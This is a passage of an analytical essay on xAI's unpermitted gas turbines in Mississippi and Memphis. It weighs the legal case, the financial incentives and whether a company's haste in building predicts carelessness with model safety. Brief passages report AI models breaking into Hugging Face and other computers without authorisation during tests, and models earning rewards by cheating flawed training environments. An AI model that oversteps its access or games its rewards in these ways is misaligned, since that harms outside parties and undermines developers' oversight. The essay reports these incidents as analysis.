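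Southaven's mayor also expects more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, county and schools, Scientific American reports, and Mississippi's governor calls xAI's $20 billion expansion the largest private investment in the state's history. George Payne, another alderman, said it was hard for any community to turn that down.

These are good reasons to build a data centre but not to build it without precautions. With permitted turbines and proper controls, the same site would pay much the same taxes and serve the same users, only some months later. The haste is justified only if those months are worth more than the harm from skipping the precautions. Most of that value goes to the company as revenue, while the neighbours breathe the exhaust. Masley himself calls the added pollution at Musk's site "unacceptable", and he doubts that residents would accept extreme air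 pollution or noise in exchange for a data centre's benefits.

National security could make a delay of a few months matter much more. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked a federal court to dismiss the NAACP's suit, arguing that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was one of only four proprietary frontier models that could support national security work. If an American delay might give China a lasting advantage, some extra smog in Mississippi could seem worth accepting.

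The same reasoning extends to model safety. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "speed wins" in military AI, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI systems that don't reliably pursue the goals people intend. Anyone who accepts national security as an excuse for unpermitted turbines will find it hard to reject the same excuse from a developer that shortens a safety test.

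The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that competition with China has no finish line. The space race ended with a flag on the Moon, but AI development has no comparable endpoint. They say a country could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering or crippling its rival, which they consider monstrous and which no official openly proposes.

They also argue that going faster helps the other side catch up, because AI knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on a leader's outputs. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16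 million exchanges with its models.

Some technologies give lasting leads. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the advantage rests on factories, capital and know-how that is hard to copy. Data centres are more like these than like an algorithm, so the argument that leaks erode a lead is weaker for construction than for models. Arbel and Tokson accept that a sustainable American lead may depend on data centres and power generation. They still want the government to weigh the costs and benefits of building them, as it does for other industries, and not to skip that step because of a race.

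Their argument would fail if AI systems could improve themselves so quickly that a lead of a few months kept growing. They doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. If they are wrong, both haste and every precaution that slows it down would be worth more to whoever is ahead.

Arbel and Tokson say that belief in a race can create one, because each side takes the other's investment for a threat. Their article therefore doesn't show that nobody is racing, despite its title. They add that the idea of a race puts real pressure on AI laboratories or gives them "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. If they are right, one justification for haste disappears, but race dynamics may still cause it.

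### How to tell a race from a careless firm

The competing explanations predict different things about xAI's rivals and about how conduct changes over time.

| Main cause | Rivals facing similar delays | When competition tightens | When permits get faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careless firm | Mostly wait or fit controls | Rivals change little | The careless firm still skips precautions |
| Slow rules | Skip precautions where queues are long | Little changes unless queues grow | Precautions return |
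| Race dynamics | Skip similar precautions, especially if they are behind | Precautions weaken across the industry | Developers set earlier deadlines and still skip precautions |

Similar conduct by rivals wouldn't by itself prove a race. It would be stronger evidence if a developer waited for its permits while comfortably ahead, then stopped waiting once a competitor caught up. For xAI, the equivalent evidence would be taking more care once it is no longer behind.

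Counting violations could be misleading because EPA is changing the rules. If EPA reclassifies temporary turbines as mobile equipment, the number of unpermitted turbines could fall to zero without any being switched off. It would be safer to measure things that don't depend on the legal definition, such as whether a turbine has a catalyst on its exhaust and how long it runs without one.

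## The case that building choices say little about model safety

Even if xAI did cut corners at Southaven because of competition, and its rivals would do the same, it wouldn't follow that any of these firms is careless with its models. A surgeon who drives too fast may still be careful when operating. A critic of the inference can argue that an unsafe model hurts its developer as well as strangers, that testing costs less than waiting for a permit, that different people make decisions about construction and model safety, and that a firm may hurry its building because it cares about safety.

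### Who gets hurt

Turbine exhaust mostly harms people who aren't the developer's customers, and the fines are small compared with the revenue. A faulty model is more likely to harm the developer's customers and damage its reputation.

Events in the summer of 2026 support this contrast. During an internal test, several of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real computers during security tests. Both companies then paused some of their training. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both were preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Their staff were also pressing them, and more than 1,100 employees of four AI developers had signed an open letter asking the US government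 to help create a way to slow the most advanced AI work if necessary.

Those incidents were small enough for a company to survive. A firm that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause is "judgment-proof", so it has too little reason to prevent that harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests testing whether AI developers could pay damages of about $20 billion, an amount insurers could feasibly cover. A company worth a trillion dollars could probably pay that, but not the damages from a much larger disaster.

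Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removed the risk would save society four times its price, but it would cost the company's shareholders at least $4 billion more than it saved them.

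Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. If so, the worst model risks resemble smoke from a power plant, since nearly all the harm falls on other people. Executives would also suffer in a global catastrophe, so they have a personal reason to be careful with models that they don't have with turbines. But as in Gan's model, each firm would still count only its own share of the loss.

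Weil's remedy is for courts to impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the penalty has to come then because nobody could enforce the judgment after a real catastrophe. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such accidents might be hard to identify, and Weil accepts that the scheme deters only disasters that resemble smaller, more likely incidents.

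Reputation probably has the same limit. A break-in at another company embarrasses a developer and prompts it to fix the cause. A danger that gives no warning before it does enormous damage doesn't hurt the developer's reputation in the meantime. Self-interest is therefore a good reason to expect developers to take more care with models than with air pollution when model failures are frequent and visible, but a poor reason when they are rare and catastrophic.

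### The price of a test and the price of a delay

Testing a model looks like a small burden compared with waiting a year for an air permit. The best-known estimate of the burden of safety rules comes from Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), which covers a particular set of legal duties, mainly those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The largest developers would have to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results to the government and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

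Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests. Alexander guessed their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a big company to do the same work, because it would pay higher salaries. He put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-6 at $25–75 billion, so the tests would add about 0.03–0.1%. People working at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. He thought the next round of demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

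*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, argues that safety work can't be separated from the rest of a company's work. Its example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but slows the business by far more than that. The reply adds that the delay may be worth it, since Facebook presumably keeps its lawyers for a reason. Alexander's 1% already includes some delay, so the dispute is over how much delay safety work causes.

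Neither estimate covers what a developer must do after finding a serious problem, which can cost far more than the test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face break-in and to signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also began monitoring its models more closely, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The next month it held back a finished model that its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI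 delays latest model over security concerns*).

Anthropic also gave up time. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had stopped work on most new features.

Two weeks' use of a gigawatt of computing is worth about $400 million at the lower SemiAnalysis estimate, or 16 times Alexander's $25 million. This isn't an estimate of what OpenAI's pause cost, because OpenAI didn't switch off a gigawatt, and it carried on with much of its other work. But the comparison does suggest that delay matters more than testing budgets in model development, as it does in construction. An air-quality study is also cheap, and developers are tempted to skip the permit because of the wait.

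Some difference remains, because a developer would gain only a few weeks by cutting a test, compared with a year by ignoring a permit, and a few weeks are easier to give up. But it would also run less risk of being caught, because it controls its own tests, unlike a public comment period, and can shorten them without anyone outside noticing.

### Who chooses the turbines and who tests the models

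The people who order turbines for a data centre have probably never tested a model for dangerous abilities. Developers often rent their computing power, and the landlord or its contractor may then choose the generators. For example, xAI had already powered Colossus 1 when Anthropic took a lease there. A tenant can refuse a landlord with a bad record, but taking the lease is a different decision from running turbines without a permit.

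OpenAI divides the work clearly. *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes three infrastructure groups under one executive, Sachin Katti, covering data centre design, dealings with suppliers, and operations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams in March 2026. The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities* (2026) reports that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres "at unprecedented scale". Someone who doubts that building choices reveal much about model safety could welcome this change, because the executive trying to build quickly no longer directly supervises safety testing. But the change also suggests that Altman thought funding and construction needed his attention more than safety did, which is less reassuring.

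Separate teams can still answer to the same executives. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the safety framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI has since moved its safety staff into its research organisation. The Next Web reports that the company says this will give safety staff a say in a model from the start and not just before launch, while critics say it will make it harder for them to delay or block a product.

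Top management is most likely to step in when a choice causes a long delay or costs a lot of money. An engineer can pick a brand of turbine, and a researcher can design a test, without asking the chief executive. Opening a site months late or holding back a finished model affects revenue, investors and promises to customers, so top management usually decides. The division of labour therefore gives more protection in routine work than when safety staff want a delay that the company badly wants to avoid, which is when protection would matter most.

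The degree of separation also varies between firms. xAI built Colossus itself, and its own project lead pushed the pace, so the turbines there are better evidence of how xAI is managed than a rented building is of how its tenant is managed.

### Hurrying for the sake of safety

A firm may give little thought to its neighbours and still be careful about its models, because it ranks the risks differently. Someone who believes that AI could kill billions of people might hire excellent safety researchers but regard a few hundred tons of NOx as a minor matter. But a company that breaks the law because it considers the rule unimportant has shown that it will decide for itself which rules to follow. Outsiders would then need to know which model safety rules it also considers unimportant.

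A more ambitious defence is that a careful company has a duty to stay at the frontier, among the developers of the most capable models. On this view, somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does, so it is better that somebody careful builds it. A company with the best models can study new dangers early, attract researchers who worry about them and influence the rules that governments write. If it drops out, its rivals will carry on, and fewer people who worry about those dangers will work at the frontier. Staying there takes enormous computing power, so the careful company needs its data centres as soon as its rivals have theirs.

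Alexander describes a national version, in which the more important AI will be, the more it matters that free countries develop it first. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also propose limits on how far AI should surpass people.

If the argument is right, building quickly can help a company test carefully. A company that saves six months on construction can use them for testing and still release its model before a less careful rival. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, too, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. A company that accepts the argument could consistently run turbines without a permit and test its models scrupulously, because releasing a dangerous model would completely defeat its purpose and smoke over Mississippi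 would not.

But a company's rivals can build faster too. If they do, no company extends its lead or gains time for testing, and people living nearby still breathe the exhaust. Even a company that gets ahead must still choose to use that time for safety work, and it may prefer to extend its lead.

When the race is close, the belief also stops being a reason to keep the tests intact. If a reckless rival's victory would be disastrous, a company that is only weeks ahead can justify shortening its own tests by the same reasoning that justified the turbines. OpenAI's 2025 framework left room for something like this. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders also cannot easily tell a sincere believer from a company that only wants the revenue, because both would give the same explanation.

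### What still connects the two

Defenders of the inference can reasonably reply that, despite these differences, the same executives and investors want both the building and the model finished, often by the same date. If they promise a launch in June, the builders and the testers both have to plan their work to meet that deadline.

Building choices also affect model safety through computing power. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, after employees complained that it was a drag on the company's computing resources. Safety monitoring uses those resources too. When a data centre opens late, monitoring has to share fewer chips with training and customers, while a site that opens early makes it easier to find chips for safety work.

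Anthropic's account shows that haste can affect work on models even at a firm that puts great weight on safety. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, faster than its systems could vet them. Some let a model earn rewards by cheating. In April, the company froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some faulty environments still got through afterwards, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents it reported in July.

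The freeze is also evidence for the other side, because Anthropic's managers chose to lose a month, and shared leadership can spread caution through a company as well as haste. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but remained "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A pause that depends on executives' judgement at the time may not happen when a rival is about to launch. Anthropic distinguishes between putting safety before speed inside one company and preventing a race to the bottom across the industry, and says the second needs coordination with government. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI makes a similar case for common rules, arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground. Both appeals assume that competition affects model safety.

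Developers' internal schedules would help settle how closely construction and model safety are linked. When a data centre opens three months late, a developer can delay its next model by three months and keep the planned testing period, or keep the release date and shorten the tests. Delaying the release would suggest that model safety is well protected from construction problems, while shortening the tests would suggest that the same deadline governs construction and testing. It would also help to know who approved running the turbines, whether the same people set release dates, and whether their pay depended on meeting those dates. Records of safety staff's advice would be even more useful, especially if they showed whether executives overruled it more often when a competitor was close to a launch.

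## Did xAI break the air rules, and what did it gain?

xAI has assembled two power plants from trailer-mounted gas turbines, one in Memphis and one just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. At both, it ran turbines before it had an air permit, after local officials said that it didn't need one. In October 2026 a federal judge rejected the main legal argument for that view at Southaven. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

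### Memphis: 35 turbines and a 364-day rule

xAI got Colossus 1 ready in 122 days in 2024 by fitting out a vacant factory, but the local grid could not yet supply all the power it wanted. The company brought in gas turbines on trailers, eventually as many as 35, and had no permit for any of them. The county health department treated a turbine as temporary, and therefore exempt, if it stayed in one place for no more than 364 days. On that reading, a company could run a power plant of almost any size as long as it took the machines away within a year.

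Officials and campaigners then disagreed about how many turbines were running. Memphis's mayor said only 15 were on. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, had a thermal camera flown over the site, and the images showed 33 turbines giving off heat. On 17 June the firm gave xAI formal notice that the NAACP intended to sue. Two weeks later the county granted a permit for 15 turbines, which xAI had applied for in January, and the company removed the rest. No court ruled on the 364-day reading.

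When xAI planned its second plant in July 2025, its managers had just received a formal claim that running turbines this way broke the Clean Air Act, and they had seen a permit take about six months. They may still have believed that the exemption was valid, but they knew that someone was prepared to challenge it in court.

### Southaven: from three turbines to 69

MZX Tech, an xAI subsidiary, bought the Southaven site that same month. On 25 July Brent Mayo, xAI's vice-president of operations, wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about generating power there with combustion turbines. The turbines were described as "portable" in the subject line of the exchange, so xAI seems to have wanted confirmation that they were exempt more than open-ended advice.

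The department replied in four days, on 29 July. It told xAI that the turbines would need no permit because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months, as Stan reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). A full permit for a large power plant can take a year. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August.

The plant kept growing. Emails attached to the NAACP's complaint show that xAI's consultant expected 16 turbines in mid-August, 17 on 6 September and 18 on 10 September. In December the consultant told the regulator that nine more were coming. By 3 January 2026 the site had at least 27 turbines, with a total capacity of at least 495 MW.

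xAI had fitted, or was still fitting, selective catalytic reduction to 14 of the 27 turbines. These were small, at 13 MW each, and made up 182 of the 495 MW, or about 37%. The other 13 were larger and had only water injection, which cools the flame so that it forms less NOx, but usually reduces NOx less than a catalyst does.

This was more care than xAI took at first in Memphis, where the turbines had no catalysts. The consultant also told the regulator that none of the last nine turbines would run until its pollution controls were ready. But xAI decided for itself which machines to fit with catalysts. A major-source permit would have come with a BACT limit, but no regulator worked out what that limit would be, so nobody knows whether it would have required catalysts on the larger turbines.

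The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, an average of 63 tons each. The threshold for a major source is 250 tons a year, so four average turbines would have been enough to cross it. The estimate comes from one side of a lawsuit and describes potential to emit, not measured pollution, but it would have to be almost seven times too high for the plant to fall below the threshold. The margin is narrower for formaldehyde, a cancer-causing gas, which the NAACP estimates the plant could emit at 19 tons a year, against a separate threshold of 10 tons.

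In January 2026 the EPA restated its long-standing policy that turbines like these need permits even if they are portable. The NAACP sent xAI a notice of the alleged violations on 13 February, but xAI did not stop. Earthjustice is one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP. In its May 2026 statement, *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, a lawyer said that xAI had installed six more large turbines despite months of warnings. The temporary fleet grew to 46 turbines that month, 57 in June (Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026) and 69 by the end of July.

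The alleged pollution grew as xAI added turbines. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports allegations of more than 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. The later turbines are harder to excuse than the first 18. In August 2025 xAI had a recent letter from its regulator and no federal statement about its plant, but by the spring of 2026 it knew EPA's policy and which provisions the NAACP accused it of breaking.

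Mississippi approved permits for permanent turbines at the site in March 2026. Those permits covered different machines, most of which xAI had not yet built, so the temporary turbines still had no permits. The oldest had been on site for a year at the end of July, when the exemption should have run out. On 31 July, Nguyen reported in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (2026) that xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, had agreed with the regulator to remove all the temporary turbines.

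The regulator also let some turbines run for five months beyond the 12-month limit because the permanent ones were late, according to Lin (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). By the end of August, the company said it had shut down 11 turbines (Bennett, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, 2026).

xAI calls the turbines "truly temporary" and points out that a state order now sets a retirement date for each one. The removals support that description. The complaint argues the opposite from the building work: xAI set the turbines on concrete pads, which cost more and last longer than gravel or timber mats, and put up transformers and what look like switch houses. That evidence seems weak, since a company planning a permanent plant on the same land might want such things anyway. The five-month extension is more damaging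 to xAI's position. The regulator had excused the turbines partly because they would leave within a year, then let some of them stay when the year was up.

### Does a turbine on a trailer need a permit?

Each state writes a plan for meeting federal air standards. Once EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. Mississippi's plan requires a permit before anyone builds a new stationary source of the main air pollutants. It lists 15 exceptions, including recreational heaters, equipment for preparing food for sale and "mobile sources". According to the complaint, none of them covers equipment that is merely temporary, so xAI's defence depends heavily on whether its equipment counts as "mobile".

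A turbine on a trailer is mobile in the everyday sense, but the NAACP argues that the law uses the word for machines that pollute as they move, such as cars, trains and construction equipment. EPA's emission standard for gas turbines supports this reading. It counts a turbine as stationary if it is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". The Southaven turbines closely fit this description because they travel on trailers but stand still to generate power.

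The argument based on time has a better basis in federal law, which does have a 12-month exemption for portable engines. But the exemption applies only to "nonroad engines", and the Clean Air Act's definition of those excludes machines already subject to EPA's standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover stationary turbines that can burn at least 10 million Btu of fuel an hour. At the fuel rate Bird and colleagues use for small turbines, a 13 MW turbine burns about 139 million. If the NAACP is right, the exemption never applied to such a turbine, regardless of how long it stayed.

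xAI's remaining defence is that it did what its regulator told it. A company that asks first and receives a written answer has behaved better than one that asks nobody. However, Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* reports the NAACP's argument that the state department has no authority to excuse a polluter from permits that federal law requires. Mississippi's own rules say that even a permit doesn't protect its holder from liability for building or operating equipment in breach of federal law. It would be odd if a letter saying that no permit was necessary gave more protection than the permit itself.

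Judge Debra Brown ruled on these points on 30 October 2026, when she refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Stan reports that she found the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that the view did not bind the court. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan.

The judge has not yet found that xAI broke the law. At this stage, the question is whether the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if the facts they allege were true. The NAACP must still prove what the turbines could emit and who operated them. But the meaning of "mobile source" is mainly a legal question, and the judge has ruled against xAI on it. Many of the facts come from the company's own consultant, and anyone can count turbines in the aerial photographs. If the ruling survives an appeal, the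 court will probably find that xAI needed a permit for the Southaven plant.

The regulator's letter could still help xAI when a court sets the penalty. The Clean Air Act requires judges to consider good-faith efforts to comply and how much money the company made by not complying. xAI has a plausible claim to good faith for the summer of 2025, but a much weaker one for the turbines it added the following spring.

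xAI also disputes the harm. It says Southaven and Memphis officially meet the federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that monitoring and expert modelling show no violations from the turbines. The NAACP replies that local monitors have recorded ozone above the standard for several years. Both could be right, because an area can keep its official status after its readings worsen. But even if xAI's modelling is sound, it doesn't answer the claim about permits, because the company ran the turbines before any permit review could test that modelling.

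EPA's plan to treat some on-site turbines as mobile equipment might not help xAI either. According to the complaint, Mississippi's air-quality plan adopts the federal major-source rules as they stood on 27 December 2023. A new federal definition would probably help companies that install turbines in future more than it would help one that installed them in 2025.

### Who may enforce the law

The Clean Air Act requires private plaintiffs to give 60 days' notice before bringing most claims. The NAACP sued on 14 April, 60 days after its notice letter. On 6 May it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the unpermitted turbines while the case continued.

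xAI and the Justice Department both asked the court to dismiss the case on 15 June. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supported them in a letter that urged the judge to protect "vital state and national interests". The government's national security argument rested on the military's use of Grok. A later filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), put numbers on it: in an operation named Epic Fury, Grok had helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours.

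The government wanted the suit to end for national security reasons, but it made a separate legal argument that it had the power to end it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) starts from the fact that any fines would go to the US Treasury, not to the neighbours. It argues that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to execute federal law, so a private group can't pursue the government's penalties when the government objects. The Clean Air Act lets the government join a citizen suit at any time, and the department read that as including a right to end the suit.

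This argument is hard to reconcile with the Act, which already defines when government enforcement blocks a private suit. Private plaintiffs can't bring most claims if EPA or the state has sued over the same violation and is pursuing the case diligently. Neither had sued xAI. On the department's reading, the government could block private enforcement without enforcing anything itself, which would leave the diligence requirement with little purpose.

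The department's first motion also contained an apparent mistake, because EPA had not joined it. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, joined in July, as Kanu and Wittenberg reported in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (2026). EPA had said in January that such turbines need permits, and its head was now asking a court to end a suit over missing permits. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because the government was arguing about who may enforce the rule, not what it requires. But they show that xAI had little to fear from federal regulators.

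By September Judge Brown had not issued a written ruling on the government's request. The government treated the delay as a refusal and appealed on 18 September. On 12 October xAI filed a brief supporting the appeal and asking for the case to be paused in the meantime. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes the company's prediction that Grok "would effectively cease to function" if the court turned off the turbines. xAI also predicted billions of dollars in losses and said that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

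The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 19 October Judge Brown held that the appeal came too early. She allowed EPA's administrator to join the case but held that joining did not give the administrator the power to end it. She wrote that Congress "intended to allow individuals to sue" even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the Act.

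The judge gave the government until 23 October to file a pleading if it wanted to take part. It filed a claim against the NAACP that day, asking the court to declare that the suit can't continue over the government's objection. The government may have filed the claim to get a ruling it can appeal, since the judge had rejected much the same argument four days earlier.

Her decision of 30 October also dealt with xAI's own constitutional argument, that citizen suits of this kind are unlawful because only the executive may enforce federal law. Bot Mutiny quotes her reasoning that such plaintiffs "sue on their own behalf" and don't use the government's power, because the penalties they ask for make up for harm they have suffered. xAI may well raise the argument again on appeal.

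The outcome also matters to other developers. The law firm analysis *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, from Greenberg Traurig, says that a ruling for the plaintiffs would confirm that private groups can sometimes sue even when a state agency has approved the conduct. A ruling for the government would strengthen federal intervention where regulators choose not to act. A developer with friendly officials in Washington and the state capital would then have much less reason to worry about a doubtful exemption.

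As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on xAI's liability, the injunction or the government's new claim. The last temporary turbines are due to be removed by the start of 2027, possibly before any court decides whether they needed a permit.

### How much time the turbines saved

SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that xAI had built as much capacity at Colossus 2 in six months as Oracle, OpenAI and the data centre builder Crusoe had built in 15 months at their joint site in Abilene, Texas. The firm judged xAI's progress by counting cooling units in satellite photographs, and found enough for about 200 MW by late August.

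The turbines explain little of that particular lead. On 18 August xAI's consultant told Mississippi's regulator that three were on site, and at 13 MW each they could generate 39 MW. Almost all the rest of the power plant came after the cooling equipment. A more likely cause is that xAI bought a finished warehouse, while the Abilene partners started on open land. The turbines might have contributed indirectly, because a company that expects to wait a year for electricity has less reason to install its cooling quickly.

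On-site power matters more to when the computers could run. If xAI had waited for the permit that Mississippi granted in March 2026, it would have started generating power at Southaven at least seven months later than it did. That would have been about 13 months after it began the project, close to the 15 months at Abilene. On this measure, running without a permit could account for roughly seven months of the nine-month gap.

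Applying earlier could have shortened the wait. xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025 but didn't write to the regulator about turbines until late July. If it had applied for a permit in March and Mississippi had taken six months, as Memphis did, it could have had an answer in September or October. The lawful route would then have delayed xAI by two or three months. However, a permit for a major source usually takes longer, and the turbines that Mississippi approved in March 2026 were still under construction that July, so a delay of more than seven months is also possible. Two to seven months seems a reasonable range, but the comparison covers only two sites, with different buildings and different access to the grid.

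xAI's speed doesn't depend only on unpermitted power. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, think that its parent company, SpaceX, may now be the fastest data centre builder in the world. They count 3.6 gigawatts under construction and report a plan for about 13 gigawatts in 2027, which would roughly equal everything Google has built since 1999. A company that builds this quickly is more likely than a slow one to have chips installed and waiting for electricity, so it gains more from every month it cuts from the wait.

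### A day's revenue against a day's fine

Pandey and colleagues estimated that a gigawatt brings in $10–12 billion a year. At that rate, 495 MW brings in about $14–16 million a day. The table compares this with the maximum fine of $124,426 a day, first for a single violation and then counting each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation. The longer period runs from August 2025 to the end of February 2026, just before Mississippi approved the permanent turbines.

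| | Per day | Over seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from 495 MW | $13.6–16.3 million | $2.9–3.5 billion |
| Maximum fine, one violation | $0.12 million | $26 million |
| Maximum fine, 27 violations | $3.4 million | $712 million |

The seven-month figures are too high for both revenue and the larger fine, because the plant had only three turbines in early August and did not reach 27 until around the new year. The daily figures are a better guide. The fine for a single violation would be less than 1% of daily revenue, and the fine for 27 would be between a fifth and a quarter of it.

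It is unclear how a court would count violations. A major-source permit covers a whole plant, which is a reason to count the lack of one as a single violation. The NAACP also alleges breaches of emission limits and of rules on monitoring and record-keeping, which could add to the total. The figure is also the maximum penalty, and a judge could impose much less.

xAI gained less than the revenue, because computing equipment is expensive. Epoch AI put the price of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion for 340 MW. At that rate, hardware for 495 MW would cost nearly $19 billion, or about $10 million a day if it lasts five years. Fuel would add around $500,000 a day at a gas price of $4 per million Btu. That would leave a profit of about $3–5 million a day, before staff, turbines and other costs. A fine of $3.4 million a day would take most of that profit.

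But if a company already owns its chips, they cost it the same even if they sit idle for a month, because they go out of date whether or not they have electricity. Waiting would save xAI only the fuel and some other running costs, and would lose it nearly all the revenue. Even 27 fines a day would then be much cheaper than waiting. The temptation not to wait is therefore greater for a developer that buys its chips first and looks for power afterwards than for one that times its chip orders to match a permit.

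Some of the plant may also have been spare capacity. The thermal photograph from October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running. If only half the plant's capacity powered computers at any moment, revenue would be about $7–8 million a day, still more than twice the larger fine.

xAI's own business gives a rough check on the value. The company leases computing capacity to Anthropic, and the rent doesn't depend on how many people pay for Grok. An estimate based on renting out computing therefore suits xAI reasonably well. Knuhtsen and colleagues are much more optimistic, and associate 10 gigawatts of SpaceX capacity with more than $300 billion in yearly revenue. That is $30 billion per gigawatt, or about $41 million a day for 495 MW. It is a forecast for a plan that SpaceX has barely begun, so the lower estimate is safer.

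xAI's warning about billions in losses suggests that it takes the possibility of a shutdown seriously. But that possibility deters a company only if a court is likely to act in time. The NAACP asked for an injunction in May 2026, nine months after the first turbines arrived, and the request was still waiting for a hearing in mid-October. A developer that needs temporary power for 12 to 17 months could reasonably bet that it will have finished before a judge acts.

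We can't tell from these sums whether xAI's managers made such a calculation or were thinking about rivals. They may simply have trusted the regulator's letter. Any developer with chips waiting for power has a similar financial incentive, so if others in that position waited for their permits, money alone can't explain why xAI didn't.

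## What fast building costs the neighbours

xAI's turbines let it start its computers months before a permit would have, and the people living nearby got the exhaust and the noise. If the harm to them was slight, xAI traded away little, and its haste is a poor guide to how it would weigh a serious risk from a model.

Most published figures are for how much pollution the plants could emit, not how much was measured. Researchers have measured the air mostly in Memphis, where xAI's first plant was much smaller than the one at Southaven.

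### How much the turbines could emit

The NAACP estimated that the 27 turbines at Southaven in early 2026 could emit 1,700 tons of NOx a year, along with 19 tons of formaldehyde, about 580 tons of carbon monoxide and about 180 tons of fine particles (PM2.5), which are small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. In May 2026 it estimated 2,508 tons of NOx for 33 turbines, according to Scientific American. WPLN News, Nashville's public radio newsroom, later reported two NOx estimates for 59 turbines. xAI's own data implied about 4,400 tons, while an analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project calculated 5,300 tons from the turbine models visible in aerial photographs.

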